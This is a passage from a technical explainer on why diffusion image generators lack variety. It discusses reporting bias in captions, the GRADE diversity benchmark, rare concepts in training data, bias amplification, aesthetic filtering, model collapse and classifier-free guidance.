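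Some in-between images are also useful. A network that learned the exact optimum for a finite training set would, with a perfect sampler, only reproduce its training images. *On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models* (Chen, 2025) proposes that smoothing lets a model produce new ones, and shows in simple cases that smoothing places samples between the training points. Mode interpolation adds images that the training data don't contain, so it can't explain why a generator keeps drawing the same round cookie.

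## What training images show when their captions are silent

Averaging doesn't explain why the cookie is round, but the training data might. A diffusion model learns which pictures go with which captions, and a caption can mention a cookie without mentioning its shape. The model's output for "a cookie" depends heavily on the pictures whose captions leave out the shape, and these may be more alike than cookie pictures in general.

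### Reporting bias

People rarely write down what a reader would assume, a habit called reporting bias. For example, "people murder" is more likely to appear in text than "people breathe". *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) explains such gaps with the philosopher Paul Grice's conversational maxims, under which speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more. Readers already assume that a banana is yellow, so a writer is more likely to mention its colour when it is green. According to *Towards reporting bias in visual-language datasets* (2023), a caption that omits an attribute fits many dissimilar pictures, and training on such captions pulls a model towards the most frequent pattern.

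The effect is visible in LAION, a public collection of billions of captioned web images used to train the early Stable Diffusion models. *Is BERT Blind?* (2023) reports a search of 2.33 billion English LAION captions for colour words directly before nouns. The most common colour word was green before "banana" and black before "swan" and "cherry". It matched the object's usual colour in only 55% of cases on one list of nouns and 71% on another.

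When captions mention unusual colours more often than typical ones, the images whose captions omit colour show the typical colour more often than the whole collection does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 900 of 1,000 banana photographs show yellow bananas and 100 show green ones. Captions mention the colour of 2% of the yellow bananas and 50% of the green ones, so "yellow banana" appears 18 times and "green banana" 50 times. The remaining captions, which mention no colour, belong to 882 photographs of yellow bananas and 50 of green ones. Yellow bananas therefore make up 94.6% of the photographs with no colour in the caption, compared with 90% of the whole collection.

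In general, among images whose captions omit an attribute, the odds of the usual value are (1 − *u*) / (1 − *r*) times the odds among all images, where *u* and *r* are the shares of usual and rare cases whose captions mention the attribute. Here the factor is 0.98 / 0.5, or about 2. If captions mentioned the color of 95% of the green bananas, it would be about 20. A model that draws yellow bananas 94.6% of the time for the bare word "banana" has therefore reproduced the pictures that go with that word, not collapsed. Those pictures exclude half of the green bananas because their captions mention the color.

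### Counting attributes with GRADE

The main test of this explanation is GRADE (Granular Attribute Diversity Evaluation), the method that produced the figure of 98% round cookies. Rassin and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model that also accepts images, for 100 everyday concepts such as "suitcase" and "teapot". GPT-4o then wrote questions about the concepts' visible attributes and listed the possible answers. The questions covered 405 pairs of concept and attribute.

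GPT-4o also wrote six prompts per concept that do not specify these attributes. Three use a common setting, such as "a cookie during Christmas festivities", and three an uncommon one, such as "a cookie in a volcano crater". If cookies stay round even in a crater, the model associates the shape with the cookie rather than with the setting. Each of 12 models generated 100 images per prompt, which made 60,000 images per model and 720,000 in total. GPT-4o then answered the questions for each image. The researchers discarded images that fitted none of the listed answers, usually because the object itself was missing.

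The GRADE score is the normalised entropy of the answers:

*Ĥ* = −Σ *P*(*v*) log₂ *P*(*v*) / log₂ *N*

*P*(*v*) is the share of images that show value *v*, and *N* is the number of values on the list. The score is 0 if every image shows the same value and 1 if all the values are equally common. With two possible values, an 80/20 split scores 0.72 and a 98/2 split scores 0.14.

Listing shapes that never appear lowers the score. If the list has six shapes and four never appear, the same 80/20 split scores only 0.28. Overlapping entries can raise it. The list of shapes for a bin contains both "circular" and "round", so a model that draws only round bins could score above zero.

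GPT-4o's answers about the images usually matched human judgement. Three paid annotators answered the questions for each of 1,000 images, and GPT-4o agreed with the majority on 90.2% of them. On another 1,800 images, all about cake shape, agreement was 92.8%. Only 3 of the first 1,000 images showed a value that was missing from the list.

The average scores ranged from 0.64 to 0.47. A selection of the models shows the pattern:

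| Model | Score, six prompts together | Score, single prompt | Pairs with default behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 39% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.63 | 0.51 | 40% |
| DeepFloyd-XL | 0.61 | 0.46 | 40% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 0.59 | 0.46 | 44% |
| FLUX.1 [schnell] | 0.48 | 0.36 | 55% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 0.47 | 0.34 | 56% |
| FLUX.1 [dev] | 0.47 | 0.32 | 56% |

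Scores for single prompts are lower than the score for all six combined because some of the variety comes from differences between settings. A model that draws only tree-shaped cookies in Christmas scenes and only round ones in other scenes scores zero on each prompt but above zero on all six combined.

The last column uses a separate measure, default behaviour, which Rassin and colleagues define as one value appearing in at least 80% of the images. Across the 12 models, this happened in 39% to 56% of the 405 pairs with the six prompts together, and in 49% to 70% of cases with a single prompt. Between 76% and 90% of the concepts had at least one attribute with a default. All of Stable Diffusion 3's ties were neckties rather than bow ties, and 99.6% of Stable Diffusion XL's detectives were men.

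A two-valued attribute with an exact 80/20 split counts as default behaviour, even though its entropy of 0.72 is above the average of every model tested. Each model's average also combines many attributes that score near 0 with many that score near 1. For example, FLUX.1 [dev] scored 0 on whether a rug at a palace has a pattern, since every rug had one, but 0.78 on the colour of cars at a dealership.

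Larger models tended to produce less varied images. The correlation between the size of the denoising network and the score was −0.70, or −0.84 when calculated on ranks. Rassin and colleagues draw no causal conclusion, because there were only 12 models and they also differ in training data and design.

Models that followed the prompt less well also scored higher on variety. The share of images for which no answer fitted correlated with the variety score at 0.80. Poor prompt-following can be mistaken for variety. *When Cars Have Stereotypes* (2025) examined sets of 20 pictures of objects and found that all 20 shared the same attribute value in 26.6% of cases. Stable Diffusion XL looked comparatively varied, but 56.4% of its images broke explicit instructions, for example by showing people or several products. *OneIG-Bench* (2025) therefore recommends comparing variety only between models that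 follow prompts about equally well.

### Whether an even split is the right target

A perfect GRADE score requires every listed value to appear equally often. One question is which of six species a bear belongs to, so a generator would have to draw sun bears as often as grizzlies. Another is whether a tablecloth has visible stains or damage, so half of the tablecloths would have to be stained or damaged, which few users would want. An even split between male and female detectives is easier to defend, but on grounds of fairness rather than accuracy.

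Rassin and colleagues avoided comparison images because they are hard to collect and may be skewed themselves. Their score is useful for ranking models on the same questions. A low score alone does not show that a model is faulty, since a model that reproduced the real-world mix of bananas would also get one.

Entropy also doesn't show which value is the default. A model that draws 80% round and 20% square cookies has the same entropy as one that draws 20% round and 80% square. *DefaultShift* (2026) compared fast image models with the slower models they derive from. In 67 of 1,152 comparisons, entropy changed by no more than 0.05 even though at least 30% of the probability had moved to other values.

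Variety could also be judged against what users want, which doesn't fit a fixed list. In the study by Khanuja and colleagues, one participant wanted different breeds for a dog playing in a park, and another wanted "crazy endings that would surprise them" for a comic-book panel. Some methods in that study produced sets that varied a great deal overall but much less in the aspect the user had named. In *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation*, Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues (2025) avoid a single overall score by having people judge one factor at a time, such as the colour of apples, though this doesn't settle how much variety is enough.

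### Comparing the output with the training pictures

Rassin and colleagues could compare output with training data for Stable Diffusion 1.1, 1.4 and 2.1, which were all trained on LAION. They chose 50 concept-attribute pairs for each model and collected up to 150 captions per concept that mention the object but neither state nor imply the attribute. For example, "a cookie on a table" qualifies, but "a classic chocolate chip cookie" does not, because it implies that the cookie is round. GPT-4o sorted the captions, and human annotators confirmed 95.4% of those it accepted.

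The researchers scored the pictures paired with these captions. They then used the same captions as prompts for the models, generated 20 images for each and scored those. They also scored the models' output for the main test's prompts, which GPT-4o had written.

| Model | Entropy, training pictures | Entropy, output for same captions | Entropy, output for new prompts | Correlation, same captions | Correlation, new prompts |
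|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.61 |

The correlations compare how often each value appears in the training pictures and in the output. For the two to match exactly, 10% to 13% of the images for the same captions would need a different value, as would 17% to 18% of the images for new prompts. On these attributes, the three models roughly reproduced the frequencies in their training data, and Stable Diffusion 2.1 was slightly more varied than its training pictures. The drop to 0.58 for Stable Diffusion 1.1 could be a small collapse, or it could come from the new prompts, which describe different settings from the captions.

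Rassin and colleagues conclude that underspecified captions are a key reason for low diversity. Their data support the narrower claim that output resembles the training pictures whose captions omit an attribute. To show that the omission itself adds to the skew, they would also have to count attributes in pictures whose captions mention them. If 90% of all banana pictures show yellow bananas, a model will mostly draw yellow bananas whether or not captions mention the colour.

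A second comparison suggests that the skew of the pictures alone explains much of the skew in a model's output. *DIMCIM* (Teotia, Ross and colleagues, 2025) studied a model trained only on CC12M, a collection of about 12 million captioned web images. The researchers selected training pictures by what was visible in them, regardless of their captions. How often an attribute appeared in these pictures had a correlation of 0.85 with how often it appeared in the model's output when the prompt didn't specify it. Ceramic bowls, for example, were common in both and wooden bowls rare in both. The correlation is about as strong as the one for LAION, but the scoring methods differed, so the two are not directly comparable.

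Flying birds were an exception. They were relatively common in the training pictures, but the model drew perched birds when the prompt didn't say whether the bird was flying. Reporting bias would explain this if captions usually mention that a bird is flying, but Teotia and colleagues did not check the captions. They warn that adding more pictures of a neglected attribute may not be enough to change a default. If reporting bias is the cause, some of the added pictures would need captions that don't mention the attribute.

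Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 had the lowest scores in the main test, at 0.47 to 0.48. Their training sets are not public, so outside researchers can't tell whether these models copied narrower data or narrowed the range themselves. LAION's 0.64 is not a fair benchmark for them because it covers only 50 of the 405 pairs. On its own 50 pairs, Stable Diffusion 1.1 scored 0.58 for the new prompts, compared with 0.64 on all 405.

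### Longer captions

Developers now often use a vision-language model, which takes in images and produces text, to write long captions for training images. Brack, Katakol and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train your Text-to-Image Model*, report that Stable Diffusion adopted such synthetic captions with its third release. If every caption mentioned the colour of the banana, reporting bias would disappear. However, a model trained this way would have had little training on prompts as short as "a banana".

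To isolate the effect of captions, Brack and colleagues further trained copies of Stable Diffusion 1.1 on the same million LAION images in the same order. One copy used the original web captions, and others used captions of different lengths written by vision-language models of different sizes. To test the models, they took more than 1,000 very short prompts from the DrawBench and PartiPrompts collections, had GPT-4o write three longer versions of each, and generated ten images per prompt.

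Training on long, accurate captions made the model better at following prompts of every length, but it made the output for very short prompts bland. Backgrounds were often a generic grey, and images for the same prompt varied much less than those from the copy trained on web captions. For example, the web-caption copy gave visibly more varied views for the prompt "fog rolling into New York City".

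Brack and colleagues' explanation is that the model makes the most generic choice for anything the prompt doesn't mention because its training captions described every aspect of the image. Omissions may even have become more informative. If a captioner describes every interesting background, a caption that mentions no background probably belongs to a picture with a plain one. That would be a new form of reporting bias, though the experiment did not test for it.

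A copy trained on captions of random length avoided much of the problem, following prompts at least as well as the others while losing less variety. Making the vision-language model's wording more random also helped a little. But writing captions from the viewpoint of different characters, such as a photographer or a biologist, made the image generator much worse at following prompts.

Captions also changed the mix of men and women in generated pictures of 150 occupations. With long or mixed-length synthetic captions, the proportions moved close to those in the training pictures. With web captions, which mention men less often, they moved less. Since all the copies of the model were trained on the same pictures, the captions must have caused the difference. This is stronger evidence than a correlation between data and output, but it comes from further training of one small, old model, and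 variety was measured by overall visual difference rather than by counting attributes.

Synthetic captions also omit visible details. Kamath and colleagues estimate that 1.7% of LAION captions state how many objects are visible, compared with 6.0% of the texts used to train LLaVA-1.5, a vision-language model that relies partly on machine-written descriptions. For spatial relations, the figures are 0.1% and 4.7%. Both human and machine captioners mention such details more often when instructed to, and larger datasets alone do not correct the omissions.

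The open recipe *i1* (2026) uses five synthetic captions per picture, which improved results most when pictures were scarce. Brack and colleagues had found no clear benefit from giving each picture a new caption on every pass through the data, so whether varied captions help probably depends on the rest of the training procedure.

Longer prompts only partly solve the problem for users. Each added detail specifies something the prompt had left open, and *Diversifying Long Prompt Image Generation through Structured Prompt Embedding Space Sampling* (2025) reports that images generated from the same prompt vary less as the prompt gets longer. However, *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026), which used generated images to train image classifiers, found that newer generators need very detailed prompts to produce useful training data. A set of prompts that describe different cookies can thus supply the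 variety that repeating "a cookie" does not.

### Measurements on newer models

Later studies confirm that newer models can be narrower, though none repeats GRADE's full comparison with the training data. Teotia and colleagues scored how evenly models spread their output over attributes that the prompt leaves open, with 1 meaning perfectly even. Stable Diffusion 2.1 scored 0.815, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large 0.799 and FLUX.1 [dev] 0.785. The differences are small, but the order matches GRADE's. All the models drew mostly wooden tables by default, but some could draw a glass one when asked, so a default doesn't always mean the model can't draw anything else.

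In *ACVA-Bench*, Wang, An and colleagues (2026) tested six newer systems on 150 abstract Chinese words, such as those for "loyalty" and "freedom". Each prompt contained only the word and a request for an image without text, and each system produced three images per word. An automatic judge scored how well each image expressed the word's meaning. The researchers also measured how much the three images differed in appearance and in central visual idea, and called a set "low" if it fell below the overall median on both measures.

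| Model | Images that express the word adequately | Low-variety sets, out of 150 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2 | 90.4% | 112 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Image | 79.6% | 49 |
| Qwen-Image-2.0 | 53.6% | 65 |
| GLM-Image | 48.7% | 19 |
| Qwen-Image | 12.7% | 26 |
| NextStep-1.1 | 10.2% | 37 |

GPT-Image-2 was the most accurate model and the least varied. It repeatedly drew wedding rings and hearts for "marriage" and a flying bird for "freedom". Qwen-Image-2.0 was far more accurate than its predecessor, Qwen-Image, but had more than twice as many low-variety sets. Some of the variety in the weaker models was superficial. In 31.3% of NextStep-1.1's sets, the images looked different but repeated the same idea.

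Three images per word are too few to apply the 80% threshold, and the medians only rank these six systems against each other. The automatic judge's scores also correlated only weakly with human ratings (0.36). Still, the gap between 112 low-variety sets and the next system's 65 is large.

Models share some defaults and differ in others. In the GRADE study, changing the attribute value in an average of 22% of their images would have made even the two most dissimilar models, Stable Diffusion 1.1 and FLUX.1 [dev], match. *Identifying Models Behind Text-to-Image Leaderboards* (2026) found that images for the same prompt differed more between models than between seeds of one model. The differences, which include style, composition, colour palette and fine texture, are consistent enough that they can be used to identify which model made an image. Common skews in the training images can explain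 why many models draw round cookies, but they don't explain why each model's cookies have a recognisable look.

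## Rare cases in the data and in the output

A generator may rarely draw a star-shaped cookie because few of its training pictures show one, because the network learned those few badly, or because it draws stars even less often than they occur in the data. People often confuse these causes because all three lead to a round cookie, but each requires different evidence. The first can be checked by counting the training pictures that show stars, the second by testing how well the model draws a star on request, and the third by comparing how often stars appear in the data and in the output.

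### How rare most things are

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, counted how often 4,029 concepts, mostly objects and activities, appear in large collections of captioned pictures. They counted a captioned picture only if the caption contained the word for the concept and an image-tagging model found the concept in the picture. More than two-thirds of the concepts were almost absent relative to the size of the collections. The same concepts also tended to be rare in all four of the collections they compared. Concept frequencies in any two of these correlated at 0.63 to 0.97, although the collections ranged from 3 million to 400 million captioned pictures and their makers had selected the pictures in different ways. Adding another web collection therefore gives a model more pictures of rare things, but probably not a much larger share of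 them.

Some image-caption pairs are of little use for learning any concept. The caption and the picture had no concept in common in 5% of the pairs in LAION-400M and 36% of those in another collection, YFCC-15M. For example, a photograph of an ocarina, a small wind instrument, teaches a model little about the word "ocarina" if the caption reads "my birthday present".

### Whether models learn rare things worse

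Udandarao and colleagues then compared each concept's frequency with how well models handled it. Performance rose linearly with the logarithm of frequency, so each tenfold increase in examples produced roughly the same gain. In a hypothetical case where going from 1,000 to 10,000 pictures raises accuracy from 40% to 50%, reaching 60% would require 100,000 pictures.

Most of the careful checks used CLIP, a network that scores how well a picture matches a text. The pattern remained when the researchers removed the 50 million training pictures most similar to the test pictures, and it also appeared in models trained only on synthetic pictures and captions. The main result for 24 image generators used an automatic score for how attractive the pictures looked. That score doesn't measure whether a picture of a wormsnake shows the right snake, but human ratings and automatic scores for matching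 the prompt showed similar trends.

A direct test of 40 CLIP models used 290 of the rarest concepts. Their accuracy was up to 20 percentage points lower on these than on ImageNet, though the gap was smaller for larger models. Stable Diffusion XL and two older generators drew the wrong bird for "Chuck-will's-widow" and failed to draw a recognisable ocarina. All three are now several generations old, so these examples are weak evidence of what current generators can draw.

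On the logarithmic curve, the first thousand pictures of something help a model far more than the next thousand. The curve shows that models learn rare things worse than common ones, but not that the presence of common things makes rare ones harder to learn, beyond the effect of having fewer examples. *CORAL* (Rodriguez, Stromberg and colleagues, 2025) reports this additional effect in diffusion models trained on collections with a few large classes and many small ones. The network's representations of rare classes overlapped with those of common classes. Generated pictures of the rare classes contained features of the common ones, and were less varied and of lower quality. The small number of examples did not fully explain these problems, because the imbalance between the classes also contributed significantly.

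*Imbalance in Balance* (2025) reports that a diffusion model's training error tended to be higher for rare concepts, such as "gramophone" and "submarine", than for common ones, such as "man" and "cat". On its own, this is weaker evidence, since a gramophone may be harder to draw than a cat. In the paper's simulation of two clusters of points, the model's prediction without a label pointed between the clusters when they were equally large and towards the larger one when they were not, as a prediction of the average should.

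A few extra examples may not be enough to make a model produce something rare, at least in language models. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) further trained a language model on about 1,000 examples that included one metaphor for each of five topics. When the metaphor used the comparison the model already favoured, such as time as a river, that comparison appeared in 48% to 92% of its answers. With the sixth most common comparison, the figure was 1% to 12%. When the metaphor compared the topic to food, which the model had never done, a single example had no effect, and for "time" it took five to seven copies to have one. In a preliminary analysis, they found that frequency in the original training text could not by itself predict which comparison the model preferred. The study does not show whether image models behave the same way.

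### The bias amplification paradox

Anyone testing whether a generator draws something less often than it appears in the training data must choose which training pictures to compare with. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) showed how much the result depends on that choice in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*. They generated pictures of 62 occupations with Stable Diffusion 1.4, using four prompts such as "A photo of the face of an engineer" and 500 images per prompt and occupation. For each occupation, they also took 500 training pictures with captions that mentioned it. They then used CLIP to classify the people in both sets as men or women.

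If *G* is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and *T* the percentage in the training pictures, amplification is

|*G* − 50| − |*T* − 50|.

The model seemed to exaggerate the gender imbalance in its training data considerably. Women made up 25% of the engineers in the training pictures and 10% of those in the output, so their share went from 25 to 40 percentage points below an even split, an increase of 15 points. The average increase across occupations and prompts was 12.57 points, excluding occupations where the model reversed the direction of the skew.

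The prompts, however, never mentioned gender, while 59.5% of the captions did. Captions also mentioned it more often for the less usual case. Among pictures of mechanics, 68% of the captions for women mentioned gender, compared with 30% of those for men. As with the green bananas, the rarer case is therefore even rarer among pictures whose captions leave the detail out. The odds that a mechanic is a man are about 2.2 times as high in that group as among all pictures of mechanics. For engineers, the share of women was 40% when captions mentioned gender and 10% when they didn't, and the share in the model's output was also 10%.

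Seshadri and colleagues repeated the comparison with training pictures whose captions resembled the prompts more closely:

| Training pictures used for comparison | Average amplification, in points |
|---|---|
| Any caption that mentions the occupation | 12.57 |
| Captions without gender words | 8.66 |
| Captions worded most like the prompt | 6.76 |
| Captions worded most like the prompt, without gender words | 4.35 |

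Similar wording matters when comparing training captions with prompts, because the same word can refer to different people. Training images with "president" in their captions included heads of companies and sports associations, whereas the prompt "a photo of the face of a president" mostly produced national leaders. Small changes to the prompt also changed who appeared, with "a portrait photo of an attorney" producing mostly men and "a photo of an attorney at work" mostly women.

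The researchers also used the training captions as prompts, which reduced average amplification to 0.68 points. That average is misleadingly low because many captions state the gender, and the model followed them 98% of the time. For captions that left gender out, it was 2.05 points.

About two-thirds of the apparent amplification therefore came from comparing prompts with captions that were unlike them. Some of the rest may be real, since even with the closest comparison, the remaining amplification was statistically indistinguishable from zero for only two of the four prompts. A user who types "engineer" still sees far fewer women than appear in the data's pictures of engineers, but most of that gap comes from how people caption pictures rather than from mode collapse.

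*Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), a survey, still uses the original comparison. It defines amplification as a shift away from the proportions in the training data and gives as an example the drop from 25% women among engineers in the data to 10% in the output. The example fits if "the data" means every picture of an engineer, but not if it means only the pictures whose captions resemble the prompt.

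### Other tests of amplification

Larger counts confirm that much of the skew comes from the data. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues used automatic classifiers to label nearly 200 million people in that collection by perceived gender. They also generated pictures for thousands of words, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", with two early versions of Stable Diffusion trained on similar data. The share of women in the training pictures for a word explained 63% to 64% of the variation in the share of women in the output.

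This figure measures how well the data predict which words lean male or female, but not how far they lean. A model that doubled every skew in the data would still fit a straight line perfectly. The unexplained third could come from amplification, captions that omit gender, or indirect associations between words.

Training a model without prompts avoids the problem of matching captions. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, did this with celebrity faces and fashion photographs, and labelled real and generated pictures with the same classifier. For attributes that are clearly present or absent, the average difference in frequency between real and generated pictures was only 0.71 percentage points for faces and 0.98 for clothes. For attributes that are a matter of degree, it was at least 3.25 and 4.73 points. Many pictures lie close to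 the classifier's dividing line for these attributes, so slight changes in appearance can change many of the labels. A GAN had larger shifts than a diffusion model of similar image quality.

Diffusion training by itself thus seems to preserve common attributes fairly well. The averages are weaker evidence that it preserves rare ones, because a loss of 0.71 percentage points hardly matters for an attribute found in 40% of pictures but would remove most occurrences of one found in 1%.

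Sampler settings can change how often rare cases appear in the output without retraining the model. In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) generated images of lawyers with Stable Diffusion 2.1 and varied the number of denoising steps. The share of men ranged from 94.9% to 98.7% and tended to rise with more steps, so the share of women fell from about 5% to about 1%. The share of men kept rising well after picture quality had stopped improving.

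Some models were trained on digits with coloured backgrounds, where most examples of a digit had the same colour. Sampling with few steps made the usual colour less common than in the data, and sampling with many steps made it more common. The number of steps had this effect only when the sampler added fresh noise during sampling. Roos and colleagues suggest that errors from large steps push some pictures off the usual path. In the one-number cookie example, too few steps made the rare square shape even rarer, so fewer steps do not always preserve rare cases. Stronger guidance towards the prompt also increased the skew. Because these settings affect the result, a claim that a model amplifies the skew in its data is incomplete without them.

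### Filtering pictures by aesthetic score

Developers can lose rare pictures before training starts. Many leave out pictures that a model gives low scores for attractiveness, and the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor is widely used for this scoring. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026), an audit of the predictor, describes a dataset of English-captioned pictures from LAION-5B with scores of at least 4.5. The audit also examined a stricter cut-off of 6.5.

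A cut-off removes a larger share of any kind of picture that scores lower on average, even if the difference is small. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95% of cookie pictures are studio photographs with an average score of 5.5 and 5% are kitchen snapshots with an average of 4.5, and that both have a standard deviation of 1. A cut-off of 4.5 keeps 84% of the studio photographs and half of the snapshots, so the snapshots' share falls from 5% to 3%. A cut-off of 6.5 keeps 16% of the studio photographs and 2% of the snapshots, so the snapshots' share falls to about 0.75%. Even without mode collapse, a model trained on this smaller set will draw a kitchen snapshot less than once in a hundred pictures.

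The filter's effect on a rare kind of picture depends on how the predictor scores it, so some unusual pictures get through. According to the audit, the predictor gave high scores to pictures from websites that independent artists and photographers use. The audit also found that pictures were more likely to pass the 6.5 cut-off if their captions mentioned women, and more likely to fail it if their captions mentioned men or LGBTQ+ people.

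Aesthetic training doesn't widen every skew either. Stable Diffusion 1.5 was trained for longer on LAION-Aesthetics than version 1.4, yet Seshadri and colleagues measured almost the same apparent amplification of gender bias in occupations in both, at 12.07 and 12.57 points. Their test would not have detected a loss of kitchen snapshots.

### Training on generated pictures

The tail can also shrink when generated pictures end up in the next model's training set. Shumailov and colleagues argued in 2024 that when each model is trained on the previous one's output, rare cases disappear first and the output eventually becomes narrow. They called this "model collapse". Unlike mode collapse, it builds up over several generations of models.

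Rare cases can disappear over successive models even if each model learns the proportions in its training set perfectly. Suppose 1% of all cookies are star-shaped and the first model learns from 100 real pictures. The chance that none of them shows a star is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. Each model then generates the 100 pictures that the next one learns from. A set may contain two or three stars, but once a set has none, no later model can bring them back. By the tenth set, stars have disappeared more than 80% of the time. In the remaining cases they are more common on average, which keeps their average share across all cases at 1%. The loss comes from random drift rather than from a preference for round cookies.

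Larger training sets are unlikely to miss a shape with a 1% share, but they can still miss the rarest shapes. A shape that appears on average once in a million pictures has about a 37% chance of being absent from a random set of a million.

Real models don't copy their training sets perfectly, so they can lose variety faster. In tests by Farnia and colleagues, the output of a diffusion model trained on photographs of faces had a Vendi score of 295, compared with 514 for the photographs themselves. That loss came from a single round of training, and a second model trained on the first one's output would start with the less varied set.

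Critics reply that developers add generated pictures to their real ones instead of replacing them. In the cookie example, suppose each model learns from all earlier sets, including the 100 real pictures. If the real pictures include a star, it stays in the training data, so the chance of losing stars remains at 37% however many models follow.

Adding new real pictures also helps. If 10 of the 100 pictures in each set are new and real, each set has about a 10% chance of bringing stars back, although many sets will still have none. Real pictures limit the loss only for things they show, and how much they help depends on their share of the set. An aesthetic filter that rejects real snapshots and keeps polished generated pictures would undo some of this protection.

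### Rare pictures that a model can draw but seldom does

A model may be able to produce something that doesn't appear in a hundred of its outputs. *ADAPT* (2026), a paper on drawing rare concepts, describes an earlier method called seed selection, which uses a few reference pictures of a rare concept to search for starting noise that leads to it. The method doesn't change the network, so the network must already have been able to turn some noise into the right picture.

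The search does not show how probable that picture was. If one seed in a thousand leads to it, a user who generates four pictures has a 0.4% chance of seeing it. A search guided by reference pictures might also find noise that random draws would almost never produce. Successful seed selection is therefore good evidence that the model can draw the concept, but weak evidence that it does so as often as the data would warrant.

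In the other method, R2F (short for "rare to frequent"), a language model takes an unusual request and writes a related, more common prompt that the image model handles better. For a smiling raccoon with horns, a beard and spots, the related prompt might describe a horned animal. The image model uses this prompt for part of the denoising run and the original prompt for the rest. This probably helps because the early steps fix the main shapes, so the common prompt can establish the horns before the model falls back on a typical raccoon.

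*ADAPT* reports that the language model in R2F gives different answers from run to run, so the pictures vary too. *Rare Concept Generation via Counterfactual Inference in Diffusion Models* (2026) found that R2F can also add irrelevant details and distort the object, as in a misshapen bicycle. The paper's own method also draws unusual attributes from existing models, and the paper attributes the improvement to abilities the models already had rather than to their size.

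*Self-Improving Diffusion Classifiers with Minority Preference Optimization* (2026) used a diffusion model to recognise objects. The model reliably identified soap dispensers but often failed on lotion, ducks and sinks, which its output covered less well. The researchers then trained it further on text prompts alone, without an outside model to score the results, and it became better at representing such neglected concepts. Since the prompts contained no visual information, the improvement must have drawn on what the network had already learned.

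Few if any training pictures show a horned raccoon, but plenty show horns and raccoons, which the model has to combine. To generate an ocarina, however, it must have learned the object itself. If it hasn't, changing the seed or trying a related prompt can't be relied on to produce the missing shape, and the remedy is to train the model on more pictures of ocarinas with captions that name them.

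## How guidance towards the prompt narrows the range of outputs

Without guidance, a diffusion model often produces poor pictures that match the prompt only loosely. Most systems therefore use classifier-free guidance, which exaggerates the prompt's influence at every denoising step. This improves individual pictures but makes pictures for the same prompt more alike. Guidance acts during generation, so anyone running an open model can change its strength without retraining.

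### The formula and the usual reading

Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, train one network to do two jobs. For a random share of the training pictures, typically 10% or 20%, the network receives no label or caption, so it learns to denoise both with and without a prompt. During generation it runs twice at each step, and the program combines the two predictions:

guided prediction = *D*(no prompt) + *g* × [*D*(prompt) − *D*(no prompt)]

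The number *g* is the guidance strength. At *g* = 1 the result is the ordinary prediction for the prompt, and larger values go beyond it in the same direction. (Ho and Salimans count from zero, so their *w* equals *g* − 1.)

The usual reading of this formula starts from the fact that each prediction gives the direction in which the logarithm of a probability rises fastest. The guided combination points in the direction that raises *g* ln *p*(*x* | *c*) + (1 − *g*) ln *p*(*x*), where *x* is the picture and *c* the prompt. Guidance therefore seems to draw samples from a distribution proportional to

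*p*(*x* | *c*)ᵍ *p*(*x*)¹⁻ᵍ,

which researchers call the tilted distribution.

With two cookie shapes, round and square, the effect of guidance is easiest to calculate in odds. The guided odds of a round cookie are the odds with the prompt, multiplied by the ratio of the odds with the prompt to the odds without it, raised to the power *g* − 1, where *g* is the guidance scale. If 80% of cookies are round with the prompt and 50% are round without it, the odds of round are 4 with the prompt and 1 without it. At *g* = 3, the guided odds are 4 × 4² = 64, so about 98.5% of cookies are round.

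| Round without the prompt | Round with the prompt | Round with guidance, *g* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 98.5% |
| 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 95% | 80% | 15% |

In the second row the prompt doesn't change the odds, so guidance leaves them unchanged too. In the third row the prompt makes round cookies less common than they would be without it, and guidance makes the other shape, which was rarer, the usual one. Lee and colleagues describe guidance as concentrating probability around the dominant modes of the conditional distribution. On this reading, it does so only around modes that the prompt makes more likely.

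Guidance also amplifies reporting bias. By Bayes' rule, the ratio *p*(*x* | *c*) / *p*(*x*) is proportional to the probability that picture *x* has the caption *c*, so guidance shifts outputs towards pictures for which the prompt would be a likely caption. In the invented banana example, leaving colour words out of captions multiplied the odds of yellow by 1.96, which raised its share from 90% to 94.6%. Guidance at *g* = 3 applies that factor three times, so the odds become 9 × 1.96³ ≈ 68, or 98.5% yellow.

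### Why the samples depart from the tilted distribution

*What does guidance do?* (Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues, 2024) proves that guidance does not sample from the tilted distribution. That would require tilting the distribution of clean pictures first and then adding noise. Guidance instead combines two distributions that already contain noise, which gives a different result.

Chidambaram and colleagues use an example with two classes that never overlap. Every point in the requested class belongs to it with certainty, so the tilt changes nothing, whatever the strength. In a two-dimensional simulation, however, stronger guidance moved the samples towards the edge of the requested class farthest from the other class. For one dimension, they prove that nearly all samples end up in a narrow band at that edge. They also prove that if the network's predictions contain any error, strong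 enough guidance can push samples outside the data, which fits the distorted pictures that very high settings produce.

The result also depends on the sampler. Bradley and Nakkiran (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, show that under guidance, a common sampler that adds fresh noise produces a different distribution from one that doesn't, and that neither produces the tilted distribution. With very small steps and fresh noise, guidance amounts to alternating between ordinary denoising and a separate sharpening step.

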